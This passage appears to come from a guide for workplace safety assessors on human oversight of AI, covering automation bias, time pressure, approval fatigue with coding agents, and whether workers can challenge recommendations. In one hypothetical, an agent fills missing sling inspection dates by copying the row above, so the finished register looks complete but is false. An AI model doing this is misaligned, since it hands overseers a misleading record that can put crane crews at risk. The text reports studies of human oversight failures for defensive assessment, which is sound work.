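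Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the software guiding the crews kept working, and working software might well help people deal with a broken valve. The measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew if a particular valve was open. There were also few crews, and their own ratings of the automation fit the predicted trade-off. These are good objections to the nuclear study, but evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

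An assessor can't apply a number from this dispute to a depot, so it is better to test locally by turning the labels off for part of a shift and comparing the inspectors' findings with those of a second, slower inspection. This trial covers only a complete breakdown. It doesn't cover cases where the AI system keeps running but gives a wrong answer, which people may accept because of automation bias.

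### Agents that work between check-ins

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent may repeat all four functions in the model (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) many times before anyone looks at the result.

Two scales published in 2025 describe how work can be divided between a person and an AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites the one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which has five levels defined by the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at the lowest level, then becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. The other, by Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, also has five levels, based on how much human involvement a task should have, from none to continuous. Shao and colleagues asked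 workers which level they wanted for their own tasks. An assessor can ask the same question, because a worker who wants to collaborate may have a tool that only lets them approve its work.

Both scales describe how people could work with agents. The best figures on how people do work with them come from companies that sell agents, and mainly concern programming. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. In October 2025, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. That threshold rose to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell slightly.

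Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who seemed expert in the task handed over more work at a time, with each instruction typically setting off 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

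Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that they may instead have had harder tasks, which need more correction.

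Watching agents gets harder as their number grows. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, ran three or more at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had delegated a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. At OpenAI, research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If an agent's workday is as long as a person's, a researcher who did nothing but watch one agent at a time would see less than a third of the agents' work.

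### Approving a result or supervising each step

Suppose the second depot asks an agent to update its register of 1,000 slings. Some slings have no inspection date, so the agent copies the date from the row above. The manager opens the finished register, sees a date in every row and approves it. Someone supervising each step could have objected when the agent entered the first false date.

A finished result can hide how the agent produced it. The manager hasn't followed the work, like Bainbridge's operator who takes over without first spending half an hour in the control room, and would have to reconstruct it to find the fault. Approval at the end also comes too late for anything that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an error that can be corrected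 can still cause permanent harm if someone acts on it first, as when a crane drops a load because someone trusted a wrong date in the depot's register.

People are bad at supervising every step an AI system takes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

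In a more worrying test, described by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, about 14 per cent, while an automatic filter blocked 937. The testers stopped roughly 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used its comparison of manual and automatic review to justify making automatic approval the default on several plans in August 2026, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. Still, Bainbridge would have predicted the decline over a session.

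People seem to take more care over plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so greater care may not explain the whole difference. But a plan is short, it comes before any harm is done, and the person reading it usually knows what the work is for.

The manager could ask for a plan for how the agent will handle missing dates, and keep the agent out of the live register until someone has checked a random sample of rows against the paper records. If one date in ten is false, a sample of 20 rows has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one false date. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the manager would do better to rely on the plan.

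## Time pressure and reliance on recommendations

Nearly every safeguard that depends on a person checking an AI system takes time, including reading an agent's plan. Time pressure arises when the time a task needs approaches or exceeds the time available. An assessor can calculate it as the ratio of the time an adequate check requires to the time available. If an adequate inspection takes two minutes, the ratio is 0.4 at the first depot, where the inspector has five minutes, and 3 at the second, where the inspector has forty seconds.

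An assessor has to measure the time required by watching a careful inspector work without a queue, not take it from the schedule. If the assessor assumes that an inspection requires forty seconds because the depot allows forty seconds, the ratio will always be 1.

Slings can back up at the inspection bench even when the average inspection time is slightly shorter than the average time between arrivals, because slings arrive unevenly and some take longer to inspect than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and inspection times both vary at random, the average number of slings at the bench is r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the average inspection time divided by the average time between arrivals. That gives 4 slings when r is 0.8 and 19 when r is 0.95. If r is above 1, the backlog grows until somebody works late, holds up the cranes or shortens the check.

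Some real targets are close to that limit. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) mentions reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. If an officer needed 55 seconds for the documents, the questions and the face, the ratio of time needed to time allowed would be about 0.8 at the 70-second target and 1.4 at the 40-second target.

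Pressure can come from several directions, and different people are usually responsible for each.

| Source of pressure | Example at the second depot | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | A crane crew needs six slings by ten o'clock | The customer or the site planner |
| Fast pace | A new sling reaches the bench every forty seconds | Whoever designed the line, or the software that assigns the work |
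| Interruptions | The storekeeper asks about replacements; the inspector has to find a supervisor to sign | Often nobody in particular |
| Production target | An hourly score counts finished slings | The depot manager |

The remedies also differ, since an earlier start may solve the problem of a deadline but does nothing about a pace that continues all day. Interruptions use up available time and may increase the time required by forcing the inspector to begin a sling again. The planner who promised slings for ten o'clock may not realize that the promise puts pressure on the inspector.

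### What pressure does to the use of AI

Reliance means acting on a system's output. It is appropriate when the output is right and is called overreliance when the output is wrong. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested for automation bias among 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic tests, which need enough tumour DNA to work. If the estimate is too high, a test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

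Participants first made the estimates alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the others. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown, after which the screen restricted what participants could do.

The AI reduced the average error in estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when there was one.

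But the AI also misled people. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Among the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched sides to agree with it 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The researchers report those 38 cases, 7 per cent of the estimates, as automation bias.

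That figure is a share of all assisted estimates, but the AI could mislead an expert only when the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must have been higher. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may be cases where the expert would have given a different answer two weeks later anyway.

Time pressure did not change the number of overturned judgements, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. But the average error in those cases grew from 19.4 points to 27.8. Mean reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. On this scale, 0 means the expert ignores the AI's estimate and 1 means the expert adopts it completely.

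Time pressure can make overturned judgements more severe without making them more frequent. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20 per cent and the AI estimates 60. An unhurried expert who moves 0.48 of the way towards the AI's estimate ends up at about 39 per cent, while a hurried one who moves 0.54 of the way ends up at about 42. Both cross the 25 per cent line, so each counts as one overturned judgement, but the hurried expert is further from the truth.

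This can hardly be the whole explanation. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that reliance in the overturned cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65. With a gap of 40 points between expert and AI, that would add about 3 points to the error, but the error rose by more than 8. Chance may account for much of the rest, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and their errors varied widely. With so few cases, the steady count also doesn't rule out a moderate rise in frequency.

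The experts did not seem to notice any difference in themselves. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper, reports that their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. An assessor therefore can't detect the problem by asking inspectors how sure they feel.

### When the recommendation comes first

A larger set of experiments, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), suggests that it matters when people see an AI system's recommendation. Paid online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle,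 while others had to answer first. To create pressure, the researchers showed a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red when it ran out. Taking longer had no other consequence.

In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. Overreliance here is the share of poor recommendations that people followed.

| What participants saw | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers |
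|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, then AI | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The timers clearly increased overreliance when people saw the recommendation first, and increased it less when they had to answer first. This supports a screen that withholds the label until the inspector has recorded a finding. But under time pressure, answering first took a third longer per puzzle, so a depot that installs such a screen and keeps its 40-second target makes the time pressure worse.

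The table also shows how much worse people without AI performed under the timers. Time pressure can badly damage unaided work, so removing the AI from a rushed job may cause more errors than it prevents. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that accuracy fell from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more of the items they were looking for, which is the dangerous kind of error at a sling depot.

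An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no clear rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had already worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was gone. If that also happens at work, relaxing a target alone won't restore careful checking. The manager would have to tell inspectors what to do with the extra time, and the assessor would have to measure again.

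Hua and colleagues help explain why relying more on a system under time pressure is sometimes sensible. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. The participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could revise their own. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of the two-second trials and 14.8 per cent of the ten-second ones. Their own judgement was worse after a brief look, so they had more to gain from the system, and their accuracy improved most in the two-second trials.

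People using the system did not accept significantly more of its errors under time pressure, but there were only two errors at each speed, too few to tell whether pressure made a difference. At every speed, they did worse than the system alone. They accepted many of its errors and overturned some of its correct answers.

According to *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people short of time wrote better essays if they had a language model from the start, while people with enough time tended to do better if they started without one.

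### Longer tasks and the limits of the experiments

All these tasks except the essays take about a minute. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task in *Offloading Score*. They hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four hours. Software recorded the developers' screens and keystrokes, and an AI model estimated how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the tools saved. For example, a developer who took 100 steps on work that would have taken 150 without AI scores 0.33.

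The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 26 per cent of interactions and rejected it in 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent and 23 per cent for those with four hours.

This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because the researchers were testing their score. They assumed, based on earlier work, that pressure raises reliance, and treated the difference between the groups as a sign that the score was valid. The score also doesn't measure overreliance. Eleven developers used AI fairly heavily but understood the code they submitted well, and some of them had used the tool to learn how to do things that were new to them.

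Some earlier experiments found the opposite. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe another in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and then had little time to reconsider, which usually made them rely less on the advice. The effect seems to depend on which part of the job is short of time. An inspector with too little time to examine the sling may rely on the label, while one who has already formed an opinion may keep it if there is no time to reconsider.

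None of these studies can give an assessor an error rate for a real workplace. A countdown sets a short deadline, whereas the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of samples waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The participants had no patient or crane crew to worry about, no pay to lose and no colleague to ask, and they worked under pressure for minutes or hours rather than months. They also received bad advice often, whereas the sling system rarely passes a damaged sling, so the inspector has far less reason to stay suspicious of it. The most likely direction of the effect is clear enough to justify checking for it, but the assessor has to measure its size in the workplace.

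### What AI does to the pressure

An AI system can also create time pressure. Suppose the second depot allowed two minutes per sling before it bought the system. The manager reasons that software now does most of the inspecting and cuts the allowance to forty seconds. An adequate check by a person still takes two minutes, so the ratio of time needed to time allowed rises from 1 to 3. People are most likely to depend on the label under this kind of pressure, which the purchase has created.

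A system can also remove the easy work and leave the hard work. Suppose that 80 of every 100 slings are plain and take a minute each to inspect, while 20 are worn or dirty and take six. The whole batch takes 200 minutes, or two minutes per sling on average. If the software clears the plain ones, the inspector still needs 120 minutes for the rest, but a target kept at two minutes per sling allows only 40. The original target was workable because the time saved on easy slings made up for the extra time spent on difficult ones. English eye screening would have the same problem if software did the first reading, so anyone setting a target there should base it on the cases that remain.

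Checking AI output also takes work. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 44 software practitioners in nine organisations. The practitioners reported saving time, but also spending effort on instructing the AI and on reviewing, correcting and verifying its output. The researchers could not determine whether total mental workload had gone up or down.

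An assessor should check whether the rota includes time for verifying the AI system's outputs. Spending thirty seconds on each of 60 outputs adds half an hour to a shift. If the rota doesn't allow for this time, workers must do the checks during their breaks, do them unpaid after hours, or skip some of them.

These can all lead to work intensification, an increase in the effort or number of tasks demanded in the same working time. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw this happen without any order from management in an eight-month study of a US technology company, whose roughly 200 employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye told Laura Counts, of the university's business school, that she was regularly on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company did not require anyone to use AI, according to Axios' *AI boosts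 productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026).

People nevertheless took on more work. Product designers began writing code, which had been other people's job. Employees sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they worked during former breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, leaving AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Evening prompts lengthen the working day rather than intensifying it, but the other changes fit the definition of work intensification well.

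Ye told Counts that the extra effort often felt exciting at first. It then became the expected standard. People talked of momentum while using the tools, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

The study is good evidence of how work can intensify, but not of how often it does, because it covers one technology company and has no similar company without AI for comparison. It also shows that colleagues' expectations can have the same effect as a written target, so an assessor who looks only for written targets may miss the pressure.

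The researchers recommend an "AI practice", including pauses before major decisions, protected time for concentration and handling non-urgent AI output in batches. These are administrative controls, and they are unlikely to last if the manager still expects the higher output.

### Where the saved time went

Other evidence suggests that AI can relieve time pressure on workers. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers, chosen to represent the national workforce. Among those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of the users reported almost no change.

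The time workers saved was practically uncorrelated with the change in their output (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly took the gain as leisure during working hours. Those who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same. These findings rely on workers' own estimates, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always intensifies work.

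Suh and Oh add that organisations would probably have to change incentives to get workers to use these savings to produce more instead of saving time. Economists may see the current situation as a missed opportunity to correct, but the change would concern safety practitioners because a single revision of the targets could remove the slack that now makes the work easier.

For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among users of generative AI, 79 per cent said it had made them more productive, but 29 per cent said it had increased what was expected of them. The respondents came from an online panel and do not represent the whole public sector.

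One possible reason for the gap is that managers can't raise targets to reflect a tool they don't know their staff are using. In the EU countries, 65 per cent of respondents used generative AI, but only 19 per cent said that their organisation had adopted AI. If this explanation is right, expectations may rise once organisations officially adopt AI. The survey took place in March 2025, so it can't show whether expectations have risen since.

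Developers who use AI report both relief and pressure. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 69 per cent of frequent AI users rated the manageability of their workload positively, yet some described growing expectations to deliver more, partly from people who overestimate what AI can do. Workload also depends on how developers use the tools. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that suggestions within the code and a separate chat each lowered perceived workload compared with no AI, but using both led to a higher perceived workload than using suggestions alone, possibly because switching between them took extra effort.

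The Korean workers kept much of the time they saved, while the employees of the US company filled theirs with more work. Neither study compared different managers or targets, so they can't prove that management makes the difference. It would still be useful for the assessor to find out where the saved time has gone.

### What to measure

An assessor needs figures from both before and after the system was installed, and the earlier ones are much easier to collect before installation. The figures below, for the second depot, are invented.

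| Measure | Before the system | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed per sling | 120 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Time an adequate check requires | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Time-pressure ratio | 1 | 3 |
| Decisions per hour of inspecting | 28 | 85 |
| Median time per check | 115 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Slings waiting at 3 p.m. | 6 | 5 |

The queue is the most worrying figure in the table when read with the ratio, even though it looks reassuring on its own. Inspectors who need two minutes per check and have forty seconds should be falling behind. If they are keeping up without anyone working late, they must be skipping part of the check.

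Decisions per hour measure pace but not quality. In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, AI assistance made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports no improvement in customer retrials, the objective measure of quality. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings would have judged the assistance a complete success. At the depot, the equivalent objective measure is the number of damaged slings that a slower second inspection finds among those already passed.

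Time per check often comes from the system's log, as the interval between the label appearing and the inspector's decision. The spread of these times matters more than the average, because an average can hide very short checks. If feeling along a sling takes at least 25 seconds, a decision logged ten seconds after the label appeared must have relied on the photograph or the label. The assessor should also compare times between busy and quiet hours, and between "fit" and "withdraw" labels. A log can't show whether the inspector was looking at the sling, so it helps to watch some checks in person. Results should cover the group rather than named inspectors, or the assessment will become another way to score individuals by the hour.

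The assessor should measure the queue several times a day, because a rush before the cranes start may not show up in an average. The assessor should also note what inspectors do when the queue grows, and whether they can slow the line or call for help without being penalized. Few systems record interruptions, so the assessor should count them over a few shifts.

To trace changes in the targets, the assessor can ask for dated copies of the time allowance, staffing plan and scoring rules from before the purchase and at intervals afterwards. The business case for the system is especially useful. If it includes savings from shorter inspections, the depot planned the time pressure before it started using the system to inspect slings. To learn about unwritten expectations, the assessor can ask workers what counted as a slow day a year ago and what counts as one now.

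A direct test of reliance is to mix a few slings with known damage into the normal flow, have the screen label them "fit", and compare how many the inspectors catch at busy and quiet times. Someone must track each of these slings and remove it before it can reach a crane. The test needs enough slings to distinguish a real difference from chance, which could easily explain inspectors catching four out of five in a quiet hour and two out of five in a busy one.

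## Whether workers can challenge a recommendation

A worker's ability to challenge a recommendation is the practical power to question, refuse, override or appeal a system's output without penalty. The inspector at the second depot has very little of this power, regardless of the depot's procedure, because overruling the label "fit" requires a signature and lowers the inspector's hourly score.

"Challenge" covers four different acts, and an assessor should ask about each one.

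- Questioning an output means asking for a reason or a second look. The output stands in the meantime.
- Overriding replaces the output in a single case, as when the inspector at the first depot scraps a sling labelled "fit".
- Stopping the work halts the task until someone has settled the doubt. A crane crew can refuse to lift without knowing what the software concluded.
- Appealing means asking for a change to a decision about oneself, such as a low hourly score. Some data protection laws give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions.

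A worker can have one of these powers and lack the others. The crane crew can stop a lift but can't change a label, and an inspector who can scrap any sling may have no way to dispute a score. An override can prevent harm, while an appeal usually comes after it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that harmed people must request an after-the-fact review themselves, and many lack the means or don't know they can.

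### Eight conditions for a real challenge

An "override" button lets a worker enter a different answer, but the worker needs much more than that for the answer to be worth entering. The last column of the table applies the conditions to the second depot.

| Condition | What the assessor should find out | Second depot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Does anything prompt the worker to doubt the output? | The label appears before the inspector touches the sling |
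| Information | Can the worker see evidence that the system didn't supply? | Yes, the sling is on the bench |
| Competence | Could the worker do the task without the system? | Experienced inspectors could; some agency staff could not |
| Time | Does the schedule allow for an adequate check? | Forty seconds for a two-minute job |
| Authority | Can the worker act on the doubt? | Only with a signature |
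| Freedom from penalty | What does disagreeing cost? | A lower hourly score |
| Channel | Does the objection reach someone who can act on it? | A supervisor, if one is nearby |
| Visible result | Does the worker learn what the objection changed? | No, reports of failed slings go to head office |

The first seven conditions must hold for a single challenge to work. A worker can make one challenge without seeing the result, but workers who never learn what happened to their objections have little reason to keep raising them.

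Suppose the second depot allows five minutes per sling, drops the signature and the hourly score, employs only experienced inspectors and reports back on every disputed sling. But to save on travel, it also moves the inspectors to a central office forty miles away, where they see only the same photographs as the software. An inspector notices a dark line that could be a cut or a smear of grease. Touching the sling would settle the matter in seconds. From the office, the inspector can still override the software but can only guess whether to do so. Scrapping every sling with a dark line would waste good ones, while passing them all would leave the system's errors in place.

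Workers also sometimes follow a wrong recommendation even when they have the information to challenge it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots obeyed, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

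Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at evidence against a recommendation from people who see it and follow the system anyway. More time, or a screen that hides the system's label, may help an inspector who isn't looking. An inspector who feels a cut in a sling and still passes it has come to trust the system over their own inspection, and may need to see a record of the damage the software has missed.

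### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best-known field evidence that workers can resist bad recommendations comes from a software fault at a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether each report needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

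The county later discovered that database errors had corrupted some of the inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores in an experiment would have been unethical.

The screeners sent a report for investigation 66 per cent of the time when it was labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of the time when that label was a mistake. They were better at catching errors when the displayed score was too low. Among reports displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. The investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the reports whose scores were too low, compared with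 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had picked up real signs of risk.

These results are encouraging, with two limits. First, the screeners still followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels, and they were generally poor at spotting scores that were too high unless the score was in the top group. Second, the errors were easy to check, because the tool had misread records that the screeners could open themselves. Checking the records would not reveal the error if a model read them all correctly and still drew the wrong conclusion.

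De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped: the screeners could see the original records, had time to read them, had learned the job before the tool arrived, and were free to contradict the tool. They couldn't test which of these mattered. Employers whose experienced staff are about to retire should be concerned about losing people who learned the job without the tool, since nobody knows whether screeners who started with it would have done as well.

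*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a later study of the same tool, by Kawakami and colleagues, which found that the tool alone would have made racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. But workers' judgement can be biased too. One person interviewed for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a study of people affected by such systems, opposed handing decisions to a tool but wondered whether letting caseworkers override it was "a form of bias in itself".

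In Allegheny, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop a report that the tool rates as dangerous, while an inspector at the second depot needs approval to scrap a sling that the tool rates as safe. Allegheny's rule makes it harder to overlook a child at risk, although it also exposes more families to investigation. The depot's rule makes it harder for an inspector to act on doubts about a sling's safety. An assessor should find out which kind of disagreement is harder for the worker, and who gets hurt if the worker gives up.

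### Radiologists who questioned the system

Another field study showed that professionals with plenty of authority can still fail to make use of an AI system. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first opinion and came with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

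Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently built the AI's results into their final judgements. They had developed ways of interrogating a result by relating it to what they already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments had no such practice. They were free to disagree with the AI, but without examining a disagreement, a radiologist can't tell whether they or the AI was wrong.

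The technology in both studies is now outdated. The Allegheny tool produced only a number, and the radiologists' tools could not answer questions. Current systems can usually give a fluent justification on request, which makes a recommendation easier to question, but the justification may be false. The findings about workers are less outdated, because screeners still need the records and radiologists still need time to compare opinions.

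### What an override rate means

The override rate, the share of outputs that workers reject, is a poor measure of how well people are checking, though it is the obvious choice for the single figure that managers often want. If the software at the two sling depots never condemns a good sling, each depot gets nearly 12,000 "fit" labels a year, of which 12 are wrong. A perfect inspector would override those 12, or 0.1 per cent. The first depot's inspector catches about 11 and the second's catches about one, but both override rates would round to zero on a monthly report.

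A low override rate can mean that the tool is good, that workers have stopped looking, or that they have learned to keep quiet. A high rate doesn't prove that workers are checking carefully. An anxious inspector who overrides the tool to scrap 120 sound slings and one damaged one has an override rate ten times that of an inspector who makes no mistakes.

Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an AI system as a sign that the human check is a formality. Green describes this as requiring overseers to disagree routinely for their oversight to count as meaningful. That would make no sense at the depots, where a disagreement target of even 1 per cent would force inspectors to scrap more than a hundred sound slings a year.

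The useful comparison is between the override rate when the system is wrong and the rate when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this problem. Eight of them measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether they were right to do so. For that, the researcher needs the person's first opinion, the AI's advice, the final decision and the truth. Applied to a damaged sling, the cases where inspector and software disagree look like this:

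| Inspector's first finding | Label | Final decision | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Fit | Scrap | A justified override |
| Damaged | Fit | Use | The inspector gave way to a wrong label |
| Sound | Withdraw | Scrap | The inspector accepted a good correction |
| Sound | Withdraw | Use | An unjustified override |

An ordinary override rate doesn't separate justified overrides from unjustified ones, or inspectors who deferred to the software from those who agreed with it. When an inspector and the software agree from the start, the record can't show whether the inspector relied on the software's label or would have reached the same answer alone.

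To fill in such a table, the depot has to record the inspector's finding before the label appears. It also has to establish whether the sling is actually damaged, either through a slower second inspection or by planting slings with known damage. Without one of these checks, the assessor can count how often people disagreed with the label but can't tell how often they should have disagreed.

Other checks help to detect whether workers are holding back their disagreement. If overrides halve in the month when the depot starts requiring a signature, and the software hasn't changed, the signature is the most likely reason. A gap between day and night shifts may mean that nobody is available to sign at night. The assessor can also ask each inspector, in confidence, about the last time they disagreed with a label and let it pass. If several inspectors describe such cases at a depot with no recorded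 overrides, they are disagreeing with the software without overriding it, which the assessor couldn't have learned from the log.

### Warnings, reminders and explanations

The easiest way to encourage people to challenge a recommendation is to tell them to be careful, and the wording seems to matter. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, nine in ten of them students, acted as recruiters. Each person twice chose five out of ten job applicants, using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings, and participants could find them only by opening the pages behind the summary.

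One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

People whom the researchers had warned about errors opened an average of 15 detailed pages in the first task, compared with 8 in the basic group. In the second task, they read more of the applicants' interview transcripts. People reminded of their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but they opened about 10 detailed pages, which was not significantly more than the basic group.

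However, neither message led to significantly better choices. All the groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The warning did raise confidence, as the warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did. The warning also explained how the system worked, which may have prompted some of the extra checking.

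However, Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an older experiment, Skitka and colleagues reduced both kinds of automation error by making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps people respond much more to being accountable for a result that someone will measure than to reading a paragraph about the law. A specific warning ("this system misses cuts on the underside") would probably work better than reminding workers that the final decision is theirs, but the employer still has to check whether people catch more errors.

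A more popular remedy is to have systems explain their answers, in the hope that people will notice when the reasons are bad. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches a recommendation, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. The radiologists' trouble with unexplained results supports this.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found a way explanations can backfire. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI system's answer, which the researchers had arranged to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the answer.

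People who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning a correct answer for the system's wrong one. But among people who trusted the system and held it responsible to similar degrees, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice. This protective effect was smaller than the harmful one, so overall, people who found the system more transparent accepted more wrong advice.

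This evidence doesn't establish that explanations make people accept errors. The researchers controlled who saw an explanation, but not who found the system transparent or trusted it, so the evidence linking transparency and trust to accepting wrong advice is correlational. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and accepting wrong advice was about 0.1, which could easily be chance among 200 people. The participants, who were guessing car prices, also got no feedback and knew too little about the subject to check an explanation against experience, as a radiologist could.

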